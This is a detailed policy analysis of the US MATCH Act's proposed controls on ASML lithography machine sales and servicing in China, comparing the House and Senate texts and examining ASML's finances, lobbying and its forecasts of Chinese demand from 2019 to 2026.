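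This is less of a break with current rules than the report suggests, because the Dutch and US governments already sort immersion machines by resolution and overlay. In practice, it would drop the American condition that the buyer makes advanced chips, and perhaps move the limits. Setting those limits is the hard part, and Fedasiuk and Torres don't say where they should lie. ASML's current immersion models share one resolution, so a limit separating harmless machines from dangerous ones would have to rest mainly on overlay or speed, which upgrades can improve.

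They also want a countrywide presumption of denial, under which BIS would by default refuse to license the sale of a lithography machine to any buyer in China, listed or not. They hope the Netherlands and Japan will do the same under a binding, public agreement, unlike the unpublished understanding of January 2023.

Their remaining proposal is that allied governments stop ASML and other companies from servicing the machines Chinese fabs already have. The ban would cover any machine above the technical limits, whoever operates it, so that an unlisted fab could not keep one running for others. They expect that without such a rule the existing machines could keep working indefinitely.

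Fedasiuk and Torres want Washington to exhaust diplomacy first on both sales and servicing. If that fails, they would extend the foreign direct product rule to machines made in allied countries as a last resort. They would base this on the machines' use of American subsystems, such as the light sources made by ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer.

Buyers could evade a ban on complete machines by buying the components through other countries and assembling them in China. The ban's proponents accept this risk but argue that BIS already deals with this kind of evasion and can extend the controls to vital components. Assembling a lithography machine from parts is also much slower and harder than buying one, so they would control whole machines first and leave components to later legislation. Both versions of the MATCH Act, however, cover components from the start.

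The report concedes that its measures would reduce ASML's revenue and cause serious friction with the Netherlands, that allies might see the extended rule as American overreach, and that China would probably retaliate. It concludes that letting China stockpile machines would do far more harm, but it doesn't quantify the harm in either case.

### Two versions of the bill

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would both ban certain machines for all of China and nearly all equipment for certain Chinese companies. The House text is a complete rewrite of the bill that Baumgartner offered for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session of 22 April.

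| | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once |
| Immersion machines | All | All, apparently |
| Licence applications for sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, standard of review unclear |
| Foreign-owned fabs already in China | Exempt | Exempt |
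| Chinese companies singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei, toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already restricted, toolmakers |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The Senate text would require a licence to supply "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines" to any buyer in China. The House substitute would have much the same effect by removing one parameter, apparently the overlay range, from 3B993.f.1, the US list entry for the NXT:1970i and 1980i. That would extend the entry to the oldest immersion machines. The real change would be for the NXT:1980i and everything older, because the Dutch government already refuses to allow exports of NXT:2000i-class machines to China, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* mentions that class as the ban's target.

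A policy of denial is stricter than a presumption of denial, because a presumption leaves room for an unusually strong application. If ASML wanted to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab that makes car chips at 28 nm, it would have practically no chance under the Senate text. Under the House substitute, BIS would start from a refusal, but ASML could argue that the chips are harmless and in short supply.

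Dry lithography machines fall outside the countrywide ban, but the controls on particular companies would still apply to them. These controls cover any "applicable item", which includes almost every modern tool because it is enough for an item to contain a trace of American content or a chip probably made with American technology. SMIC could therefore lose access to dry machines and ordinary spare parts, even for fabs that make nothing more advanced than 28 nm chips.

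The versions differ in how many companies they treat this way. The Senate text covers every facility of the five companies in the table, their affiliates, and any company that has a joint venture, joint research agreement or similar arrangement with them. It sets no minimum shareholding, so it covers more companies than the BIS affiliates rule, which required 50 per cent ownership. A small firm that signed a research agreement with Huawei might face the same restrictions on its own fab.

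The House substitute does not name Hua Hong or Huawei, and would cover their fabs only if they make advanced chips. It covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US rules already restricted them on 1 January 2026. Both versions of the bill also cover every Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment, which would cut off foreign parts for China's own lithography machines.

Officials could add other kinds of equipment to the ban if China does not make enough of them at a comparable standard. The Senate text defines "enough" as 75 per cent of demand in the countries of concern, which are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese tool meets the standard if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it. These tests don't apply to immersion machines, because the Senate text lists them outright.

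Both versions exempt Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing fabs in China from the countrywide ban as long as they remain foreign-owned, but the exemption doesn't cover new foreign-owned fabs. Neither version specifies how to treat a new production hall on an existing site, which could matter a good deal for SK Hynix's planned expansion in Dalian.

### If The Hague refuses

Both versions start with negotiation. If, for example, the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the Senate text would give the Dutch government until 19 May 2027, or 17 August if extended. The House substitute would give it until 17 August, or 16 October if extended. To grant more time, US officials would have to certify that the ally is taking concrete steps towards matching controls, and report on what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

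The Senate and House texts differ in what happens at the deadline as well as in its length. Under the Senate text, the Commerce and State departments must certify for each ally either that it has adopted the controls, or that diplomacy has failed and more delay would materially undermine US national security. Only the second certification triggers controls on Dutch machines. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could decline to make it, and the text provides no automatic consequence. Under the House substitute, Commerce must extend US controls unless officials certify that all the allies have complied. The House version gives allies three more months, but it leaves the administration less room to let the deadline pass without acting.

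Once the duty applies, U.S. Senate and U.S. House of Representatives texts alike allow two ways to control a Dutch machine:

- Commerce can claim jurisdiction over the machine itself. Any US content, or a single chip presumptively made with American technology, would be enough, even for an NXT:1980i going to a mature fab, where the 25 per cent allowance now applies.
- Commerce can restrict the parts. BIS could allow the export of Cymer's light sources to the Netherlands only on condition that they don't go into machines for China. This route relies on goods that are already under US law, so it is harder to contest as a claim over foreign products.

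The House substitute is more explicit about the means. It suggests removing the exemptions that now leave decisions on Dutch and Japanese equipment to their own governments. It also points to General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule that forbids companies to service or otherwise deal in goods they know were exported unlawfully. BIS would write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers to set out the new obligations and penalties. The US could lift its controls for an ally that later adopted equivalent ones, but both versions require officials to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

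The House substitute also reflects the level-playing-field argument. It bars Commerce from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied companies. A separate clause says that nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match. That clause is hard to reconcile with the instruction to complete the American controls within 240 days, and lawyers could argue over which prevails if the allies refuse to match them.

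The pressure on allies is the most contentious part of the bill abroad. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, says controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*).

### The route through the defence bill

Tom's Hardware reported in April that the bill's sponsors had removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, but kept the ban on immersion machines. Their best chance of getting the rest enacted was the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On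 12 November Moolenaar and the chairs of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, Brian Mast and Rick Crawford, called on Congress to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill.

By then a scandal at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had given the idea new momentum. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports of the chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led members of both parties to demand stricter export controls. The scandal concerned sales of finished chips and added no evidence about immersion machines, but it made voting for any controls on China easier.

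Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the final defence package. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee had received the MATCH Act in April, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. People familiar with the private negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little. In 2025 Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove from the defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. She reported that the three bills had got past the stage at which administrations usually press for such changes.

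Opponents would now struggle to stop the package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. As of 4 December, though, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. If the measure were dropped, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Schumer, one of the sponsors, remains their Senate leader.

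### Which version survived

The reports seem to describe the House substitute. Hindustan Times reports that allies would have eight months to comply, which matches 240 days, not 150. Eastland reports that negotiators softened the servicing provisions, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The House substitute already required a licence for such work, while the Senate text told officials to refuse. The concession she describes may therefore be the House wording or a further change to it.

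The difference matters because the House wording leaves unclear whether the presumption of denial covers servicing. Its definition of countrywide controls applies the presumption to exports and mentions only "licensing requirements" for servicing. But officials must certify in their annual report to Congress that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the preceding item in that report sets a presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" refers to that presumption, ASML would get few licences to service machines in the fabs the bill targets. If it means only that American and allied officials apply the same test, BIS could approve routine repairs.

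Even a generous reading would save ASML only part of its Chinese business. IO+ puts service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, out of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk. The Dutch government has rejected the compromise, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, and its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, still wants to stop the whole bill. The bill is meant to limit the Commerce Department's discretion over exports to China, but if it passes in the form Eastland describes, the department will still be able to decide fab by fab which machines in China ASML may maintain.

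## The toolmakers' case for selling and servicing older machines

ASML has said little in public about the MATCH Act. It declined to comment when Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on the revised bill in April 2026, and it takes no position in its American lobbying disclosures. The case against a wider ban comes mostly from occasional remarks by executives, warnings by trade groups, and journalists and analysts who agree with them. Much of that case is financial, so readers can check it against ASML's accounts.

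### Why toolmakers want to keep selling

Toolmakers' supporters most often argue that Chinese sales pay for research. Hindustan Times says these sales help fund the budgets that keep Western and Japanese companies ahead of would-be rivals in China. Designing a machine costs about the same whether ASML sells 50 or 150. The NXT:1980 family is over a decade old, so ASML has probably recovered most of its development cost and can spend a good part of the price on developing newer machines. If so, a ban would weaken the companies whose lead the US government wants to preserve.

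Dassen, ASML's finance chief, has also warned that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers. A new lithography machine improves only if a fab runs wafers through it, reports the faults and tolerates poor yields in the meantime. A fab has little reason to do this while it can buy an NXT:1980Fi. Under a ban, it may buy a Chinese machine and help test it, and ASML might not win back its business even if the US later lifted the ban. Still, Chinese toolmakers of all kinds have gained market share at home since 2021, while foreign machines were on sale there, so access to foreign equipment has at best slowed them down.

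Toolmakers also object to rules that bind only some suppliers, because buyers then turn to the others. This objection would apply less to an immersion ban, since ASML's only foreign competitor is Nikon and the Japanese government would face the same deadline as the Dutch.

### How much money is at stake

The table compares ASML's Chinese business with its research spending. The sales forecast and profit come from Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), the Chinese share comes from Zhang, and the estimates of revenue at risk come from IO+. The research figure is a rounded range from ASML's annual accounts, and the conversions from dollars are approximate.

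| | Amount |
|---|---|
| ASML's expected sales in 2026 | €44–45 billion |
| Sales to China, at about 20 per cent of the total | About €9 billion |
| Service income from China at risk, per year | $1–1.5 billion (€0.9–1.3 billion) |
| All Chinese sales at risk, highest estimate | $9 billion (about €8 billion) |
| Research and development, per year, 2024 and 2025 | €4–5 billion |
| Net profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone | €5 billion |

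ASML's profit margin in that quarter was 57.5 per cent. This must be the gross margin, before research and other overheads, because net profit was about 43 per cent of sales. If Chinese sales earn the same margin, they produce about €5 billion a year in gross profit, which is as much as ASML spends on research.

Losing its Chinese sales would not force ASML to cut research, which weakens the toolmakers' case. At the same margin, its gross profit on all its sales would be over €25 billion a year. If it lost every Chinese order and replaced none of them, it would still have about €20 billion, or four times its research budget. It might choose to spend less on research to protect its profits.

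The $9 billion estimate is also close to the top of the possible range, since it equals nearly all of ASML's sales to China, and the countrywide ban's exemptions for existing foreign-owned fabs and dry machines would preserve some of those sales. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, or roughly $6 billion a year.

Losing only its service income from China would cut ASML's sales by 2 to 3 per cent. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts servicing in China at up to 25 per cent of an allied company's income. For ASML, this appears to confuse service income from China with worldwide service and upgrade revenue, which was a quarter of the company's total in 2025. None of these figures include the penalties ASML could face in China for ending service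 there. Decrees China adopted in 2026 threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, and ASML's service contracts could fall under them.

### Whether other customers would fill the gap

ASML can't build machines fast enough to meet demand. It had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, but in October it said that even this would not be fully sufficient. It will probably sell a little over €30 billion of machines in 2026, excluding service and upgrades. A 30 per cent increase would add roughly €10 billion, slightly more than its total current sales in China.

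ASML's sales outside China came to about €23 billion in 2025. If the company meets its forecast, they will exceed €35 billion in 2026. That increase would be larger than its total sales in China, which would stay at around €9 billion.

The shortage helps ASML only if other customers want the kinds of machine that Chinese fabs would have bought. Under a ban, ASML would lose no EUV sales and hardly any sales of newer immersion machines, since it already can't ship those to China. Most of the lost sales would be of machines in the NXT:1980 family. If the American Enterprise Institute's count is right, Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024. Everyone else bought about 40, so they would have had to triple their orders to replace the Chinese sales.

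Demand is stronger now, and new AI chip plants could take some of the machines for their less critical layers. It is unclear how many they would take, because that depends on how much of the unmet demand is for immersion machines. ASML couldn't quickly switch spare immersion capacity to making EUV machines, because the two use different optics and light sources.

The bill would end ASML's sales of dry machines only to the Chinese companies it singles out, but ASML may find it harder to replace those sales elsewhere. Dry machines are mostly used to make older kinds of chip, and the AI boom probably increases demand for those chips less. Nikon and Canon also sell dry machines.

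ASML could not directly replace lost income from servicing machines in China, because the machines have to be maintained where they are installed. It could use only some of the parts and specialists elsewhere. Its sales of upgrades for existing machines rose to €3.3 billion in the third quarter, which was above expectations and more than twice the highest estimate of a year's service income from China.

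The industry fairly replies that booms end. Chinese orders sustained ASML's immersion business in 2024, when other customers were buying little, and a ban would remove that support in the next slump. The House text would keep the ban in force for five years, so a judgement based on the October 2026 order book covers only part of that period.

Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. They also face stronger competition there, since ChinaTalk rates Chinese etching and deposition tools as at or near the level that advanced chips require. The research argument is therefore stronger for these companies, although the immersion ban itself would not stop their sales.

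### Chips for cars and appliances

The industry also warns about the supply of chips unrelated to AI. Hindustan Times says, without giving a source, that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. Without new immersion machines, Chinese fabs could not expand this production and supplies would tighten. According to the article, supplies of older memory chips would also tighten, just as buyers are counting on new Chinese supply to bring down soaring prices.

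A ban on sales would limit growth but would not shut down existing fabs, which would keep their machines. A ban on servicing could also cut current output. The Senate text would expose SMIC's and Hua Hong's mature fabs to that risk, while the House substitute would spare many of them because it covers only facilities that US rules already restrict. Much of the harm to car makers thus depends on which text Congress adopts.

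Chipmakers outside China could build more 28 nm capacity, but a new fab takes years, and they would have to compete with makers of AI chips for immersion machines. If they bought the machines that China no longer could, ASML would recover much of its lost revenue. Otherwise, chip prices would have to rise until building outside China became profitable. Toolmakers can reasonably warn of either lost revenue or a chip shortage, but the worst cases of both are unlikely to last at the same time.

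The two aims conflict more directly for memory. Additional DRAM from CXMT could ease a shortage for phone and computer makers, but it could also go into Chinese AI systems, and a seller cannot reliably prevent the second use while supplying the first.

### What earlier controls cost suppliers

The most detailed evidence on suppliers' losses is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). Crosignani, Han and colleagues recorded all 732 Chinese companies and institutions on three US control lists and the date each was listed. They used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that had been supplying them. To isolate the effect of a listing, they compared these suppliers with unaffected ones of similar size in the same industry and period.

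After a listing, suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the US government intended. They were also more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

Suppliers' share prices immediately fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment later fell relative to similar companies, and banks tightened lending to the suppliers. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

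The $130 billion is a loss of share value, not lost sales. It covers many industries, and the listings behind it mostly predate the US equipment rules of October 2023 and December 2024. Of the findings, the failure to find new customers should worry toolmakers most, but ASML is unusual in 2026 because its other customers want more machines than it can make. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that governments may need to support domestic demand for products they stop companies from exporting, and the AI boom is supporting demand for ASML's machines without a subsidy.

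The study also supports the case made by the MATCH Act's sponsors. Foreign companies that supplied the listed Chinese firms and were outside the reach of US controls earned more after the listings. The paper gives ASML as an example, since Chinese firms bought more of its machines while American rules restricted other technology. An allied ban would stop sales from shifting to such companies, but it would not stop Chinese customers from forming new relationships with domestic suppliers, as they also did after the listings.

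None of these results shows directly that suppliers cut research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, comes closer. Its economic model shows that losing access to the Chinese market would reduce American chipmakers' revenue and could therefore reduce their research. But the model covers chipmakers rather than toolmakers and assumes a broad separation of the American and Chinese economies, so the size of the effect can't be applied to a ban on one class of machine.

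The evidence on the other side is limited too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. But ASML had lost little Chinese business by then. China's share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. ASML's experience in this period is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a toolmaker loses its Chinese revenue.

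### Where the companies' interests part

American toolmakers agree with ASML that restrictions reduce sales, but they also object that allied competitors face looser rules. According to ChinaTalk, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ASML needs Dutch government licences for specialised parts and software for the controlled immersion machines, but it is still less restricted than the American companies. The industry's main argument for selling to China is that the income pays for research. If so, it is also an argument for making allied companies stop, because Tokyo Electron can fund research with Chinese income that its American competitors can't earn.

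The first draft of the MATCH Act nevertheless alarmed companies in the United States as well as abroad. It did more than match existing American rules, adding countrywide restrictions and broad controls on particular Chinese companies. One expert described it to Freifeld as a "runaway train". Industry groups warned of lost exports and disrupted supply chains, according to National Technology News' *US lawmakers narrow scope of China chip curbs bill*.

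Baumgartner's substitute helped some companies more than others. It dropped cryogenic etching tools, made by Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan, from the countrywide ban, but kept the ban on immersion lithography machines, which falls almost entirely on ASML. ASML and Tokyo Electron gained from its softer rule on service licences. The remaining provisions would mostly stop foreign companies from selling to fabs that American companies already can't supply. This is consistent with the bill responding more to American companies than to foreign ones, though immersion lithography was also the sponsors' main concern from the start.

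Nikon has a direct stake because it makes immersion machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also lists Canon among the bill's primary targets, but Canon makes no immersion machines, so only the controls on particular Chinese companies would affect it. ASML's suppliers also stand to lose. Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage.

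### Lobbying over the bill

ASML US's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 17 April, lists the MATCH Act among the subjects on which ASML's American arm lobbied. Its lobbyists approached both chambers of Congress and seven federal agencies and offices, including the Commerce, Defense and State departments. One of the four lobbyists is a former senior House staff member. A filing signed in mid-April normally covers January to March, so ASML was apparently working on the bill before Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April. US law requires companies to disclose which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take.

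Among other equipment makers, KLA has lobbied on export-control law and China trade policy, and ASM America on export-control regulations, according to Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying disclosures. ASM America belongs to ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools that is separate from ASML. These disclosures are weak evidence of either company's position on the MATCH Act, since a company can lobby to loosen the export rules it faces or to tighten its competitors'.

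In its global advocacy report for 2025, ASML (2026) gives "global market access" as an objective and lists €1.77 million in contributions and advisory spending, up from €1.04 million in 2023. Payments to VNO-NCW, the Dutch employers' federation, rose from €250,000 to €1.07 million, which is more than the total increase. ASML paid €103,000 to SEMI, the trade body for the chipmaking supply chain, and €60,000 to the American Semiconductor Industry Association, down from €110,000 the year before. The list includes membership fees and outside advisers but not the salaries of ASML's own lobbyists, so the full cost is probably higher.

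ASML has also had help from its government. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, met the US commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington in June to argue against the bill, The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports. He called it exceptional for a minister in his position to take such concerns to Congress.

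## How toolmakers have described Chinese demand, 2019 to 2026

ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, while the Dutch and US governments tightened their export controls. ASML had to explain the increase to investors who didn't want it to depend on China and to officials who wanted those sales to shrink. It has attributed the demand first to old orders, then to an unusual boom and, most recently, to "intrinsic" needs. It has also twice forecast a fall that turned out much smaller than predicted. The published percentages are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing.

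### What China's share measures

Each quarter ASML publishes China's share of its machine sales, which it calls net system sales. Its yearly forecasts give China's share of total net sales, which also include service and upgrades, as ASML (2024) explained in a press release of 2 December. China's share of total sales is usually lower. In 2024 China bought 41 per cent of ASML's machines by value but accounted for only about a fifth of its service and upgrade income, partly because Chinese fabs have no EUV machines to maintain.

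| Year | Share of machine sales | Share of total sales | Total sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | About 29% (estimate) | About €9.4 billion (estimate) |
| 2026 | 19% (January to September) | About 20% (forecast) | About €8.9 billion (forecast) |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from ASML's annual accounts, and the 33 per cent for 2025 comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). The estimates for 2025 assume that Chinese service income stayed at its 2024 level of about €1.3 billion. Hindustan Times calls the 19 per cent for 2026 a share of revenue. It is probably a share of machine sales, because China's shares of machine sales in the second and third quarters were 14 and 23 per cent, which average about 19 per cent when weighted by sales.

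News reports often apply a percentage to the wrong total. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue as 33 per cent. That would be €10.8 billion, which is about €1.4 billion too high. GuruFocus' *ASML beats order estimates but warns of sharp China slowdown* (2025) says China accounted for nearly half of total revenue in 2024. That matches China's 49 per cent share of machine sales in the first half of the year, but its full-year share was well below half of both machine sales and total revenue.

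Sales to China can also stay fairly steady while its share falls. In the third quarter of 2025 China took 42 per cent of ASML's machine sales of €5.6 billion, or about €2.4 billion. A year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026), it took 23 per cent of €8.4 billion, or about €1.9 billion. Its share almost halved, but its spending fell by less than a fifth. Most of the growth in total sales came from EUV machines, which China can't buy and whose sales almost doubled to €4.1 billion. China's share of all other machine sales fell from about 70 per cent to about 45 per cent.

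China's share of ASML's orders can differ from its share of sales, because ASML records a sale around the time it delivers a machine, which may be two years after the customer ordered it. ASML has never regularly published orders by country, but in 2024 it told investors that China made up a little over 20 per cent of its order backlog, when the country's share of sales was about twice that. In 2026 it stopped publishing quarterly order totals, so outsiders can learn even less about when customers placed their orders.

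### Forecasts and results

The table lists ASML's main statements alongside the rules of the time and what happened next. "Share" means share of total sales unless otherwise noted.

| Date | Rules in play | Forecast or warning | Reason given for demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | No Dutch licence for EUV machines | Sales of older machines would continue | Chinese fabs expanding mature production | Share between 12% and 17% |
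| January 2023 | Governments negotiating immersion controls | A broad ban would disrupt supply chains | Chips for cars, phones, PCs and energy | Share of 26% for 2023 |
| October 2023 | Dutch licences for NXT:2000i and later, tighter US rules | No material effect on 2023 results | Old orders filled late, mature chips | 46% of machine sales in the third quarter, 39% in the fourth |
| January 2024 | Dutch government had partly revoked licences | Controls would cost 10–15% of Chinese sales | Strong demand for mature chips | Sales to China rose 40% |
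| December 2024 | New US equipment rules, more listed fabs | Share of about 20% in 2025 | A return to normal | Share of about 29% |
| October 2025 | Dutch licences for NXT:1980i, US Affiliates Rule | "Significantly lower" demand in 2026 | Earlier years were abnormally high | Sales forecast now about 5% below 2025 |
| October 2026 | MATCH Act before Congress | Share of about 20%, strong demand in 2027 and later | "Intrinsic" demand, new fabs | Not yet known |

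Until 2022 China was a modest customer. It provided 12 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2019, the year the EUV licence lapsed, and 17 per cent in 2020. When the US government restricted SMIC in 2020, Dassen told investors that ASML could generally keep shipping DUV machines from the Netherlands without an American licence. In April 2021 Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said that export controls would push China to make its own equipment, and that European suppliers would lose the market within about 15 years.

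In January 2023, Dutch and American officials were close to agreeing on controls for immersion machines. Meyer (2023), in *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S*, reports Wennink's warning that a broad DUV ban could disrupt supply chains for PCs, cars, smartphones and energy infrastructure. On the earnings call, Wennink described an industry "bifurcating into blocs". He thought this would help ASML on balance, since countries building their own fabs would buy more machines, though he admitted the view was "a bit selfish". ASML then had a waiting list of about two years.

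### Why sales surged in 2023

ASML later used the waiting list to explain the surge in China's share of its machine sales, from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. It said that it had been able to deliver less than half of what Chinese customers ordered over the previous two years, because demand everywhere exceeded its output. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, the Chinese orders moved up the queue. ASML also stressed that these customers wanted the machines for mature chips.

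The old-orders explanation fits the timing well up to the end of 2024. A fab that ordered before the American controls of October 2022 and waited two years would have received its machine in the autumn of 2024. But China accounted for 42 per cent of machine sales in the third quarter of 2025. Unless some customers waited three years, Chinese fabs must have kept ordering after the controls began.

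ASML had much less evidence for the claim about mature chips. It knew what customers told it and which fabs it delivered to, but SMIC was already making 7 nm chips with immersion machines.

In January 2024, Mint reports, ASML warned that the controls would reduce its equipment sales to China by 10 to 15 per cent. On 2023 machine sales of about €6.4 billion, that would have been a loss of €0.6–1 billion. ASML's machine sales to China then rose by 40 per cent in 2024, or about €2.5 billion. The warning was not necessarily wrong, because it described only the sales lost to the controls, and growth in sales of unrestricted machines more than made up for them. But politicians who read it as a forecast that ASML's Chinese business would shrink would have been badly misled.

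### Two forecasts of a decline

In December 2024, after new American rules added Chinese fabs to the Entity List, ASML issued a press release that kept its 2025 forecast unchanged, at total sales of €30–35 billion with around 20 per cent from China. This implied sales to China of €6–7 billion. ASML also warned that the Dutch government might stop deliveries of immersion machines to the listed fabs if it made the same security assessment as the Americans. During 2025, ASML raised its forecast for China's share to over 25 per cent. Its sales to China that year were about €9.4 billion, about 45 per cent above the middle of the range implied in December.

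In October 2025 Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor as ASML's chief executive, told investors that Chinese business in the last two or three years had been "very high and in no way normal", and that 2026 would bring "more reasonable business" (ASML, 2025, call transcript). In its results video, ASML (2025) said that Chinese demand would be significantly lower in 2026 than in the two previous years, which would probably reduce DUV sales.

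An analyst from UBS questioned ASML's forecast on the call. Chinese customers mostly buy DUV machines, which he assumed took three to six months to deliver, so he didn't see how ASML could know much about orders after early 2026. He asked whether the forecast was just conservative. Fouquet replied that ASML had "about the same clarity that we had last year about this time", when it had forecast 20 per cent for 2025.

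The analyst had identified a weakness in forecasting from the backlog. EUV machines take longer to build than DUV machines, so they make up more of the backlog. Chinese fabs can order DUV machines and receive them within the same year, and those orders aren't in the backlog when ASML makes its forecast. ASML can therefore underestimate Chinese sales for a reason unrelated to politics.

In January 2026 ASML forecast sales of €34–39 billion for the year, with about 20 per cent, or €7–8 billion, coming from China. By July it expected total sales of €43–45 billion. China's share was still about 20 per cent, but "of a higher base", as Dassen said in the results video published by ASML (2026). That meant an extra €1–2 billion from China. Dassen said the additional demand was mainly for logic chips for use in China. ASML also changed its immersion forecast and now expected to deliver about 130 machines,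 roughly as many as in 2025, after having to speed up production again.

International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that in October ASML kept its forecast of a 20 per cent share for China. China bought about €4 billion of machines in the first nine months, and service probably added about €1 billion. To reach 20 per cent, ASML would need almost €4 billion more from China in the fourth quarter, compared with about €2.3 billion in the third. A share of 18 per cent would still be close to the forecast and would require about €3 billion.

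### The October 2026 statements

ASML published its third-quarter results on 14 October 2026, when Congress was discussing the MATCH Act. On the investor call Dassen said, "The intrinsic demand in China is strong," according to Asianet Newsable (2026). He pointed to mainstream logic chips, memory and new fabs, and expected demand to stay very strong in 2027 and beyond. Asianet Newsable describes his 20 per cent forecast as a share of machine sales, which would lower the expected amount to between €6 billion and €7 billion plus service, but ASML's documents give it as a share of total sales.

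Speaking to reporters that day, Dassen also called the bill counterproductive because it would speed up China's development of rival machines, according to a Reuters report carried in The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. He conceded that limiting immersion machines "might slow down China", but said it would not stop China from building its own equipment. The Dutch news agency ANP, carried in Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), also quotes the arguments that the technology the Americans want to restrict is already eleven years old and that China still imports considerable numbers of 3 and 4 nm chips. Dassen added that a ban could lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally at a faster pace.

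On the investor call, Fouquet called the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor "still pretty low". He said people had been discussing such a competitor for 25 years. He added that losing access to ASML's machines would give Chinese companies much more motivation, but that they would still have "a very, very long way to go".

The two men's statements are compatible. Dassen was talking about how a ban would change the speed of Chinese development, and Fouquet about how far it still has to go. If a serious rival would need 20 years without a ban and 12 years with one (invented numbers), the ban would speed up development, as Dassen said, and a rival would still be a long way off, as Fouquet said. Fouquet made both points in the same answer.

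But Fouquet's estimate weakens Dassen's argument against the bill. If a Chinese rival is 12 years away even under a ban, Chinese fabs would have to rely on the immersion machines they already have for most of that time, which is what the bill's sponsors want. The harm from speeding up Chinese development would come later, perhaps after several more generations of AI chips. Dassen's warning is a stronger argument if Chinese toolmakers can produce a usable immersion machine within a few years, and in that case ASML should tell its investors that the risk is larger.

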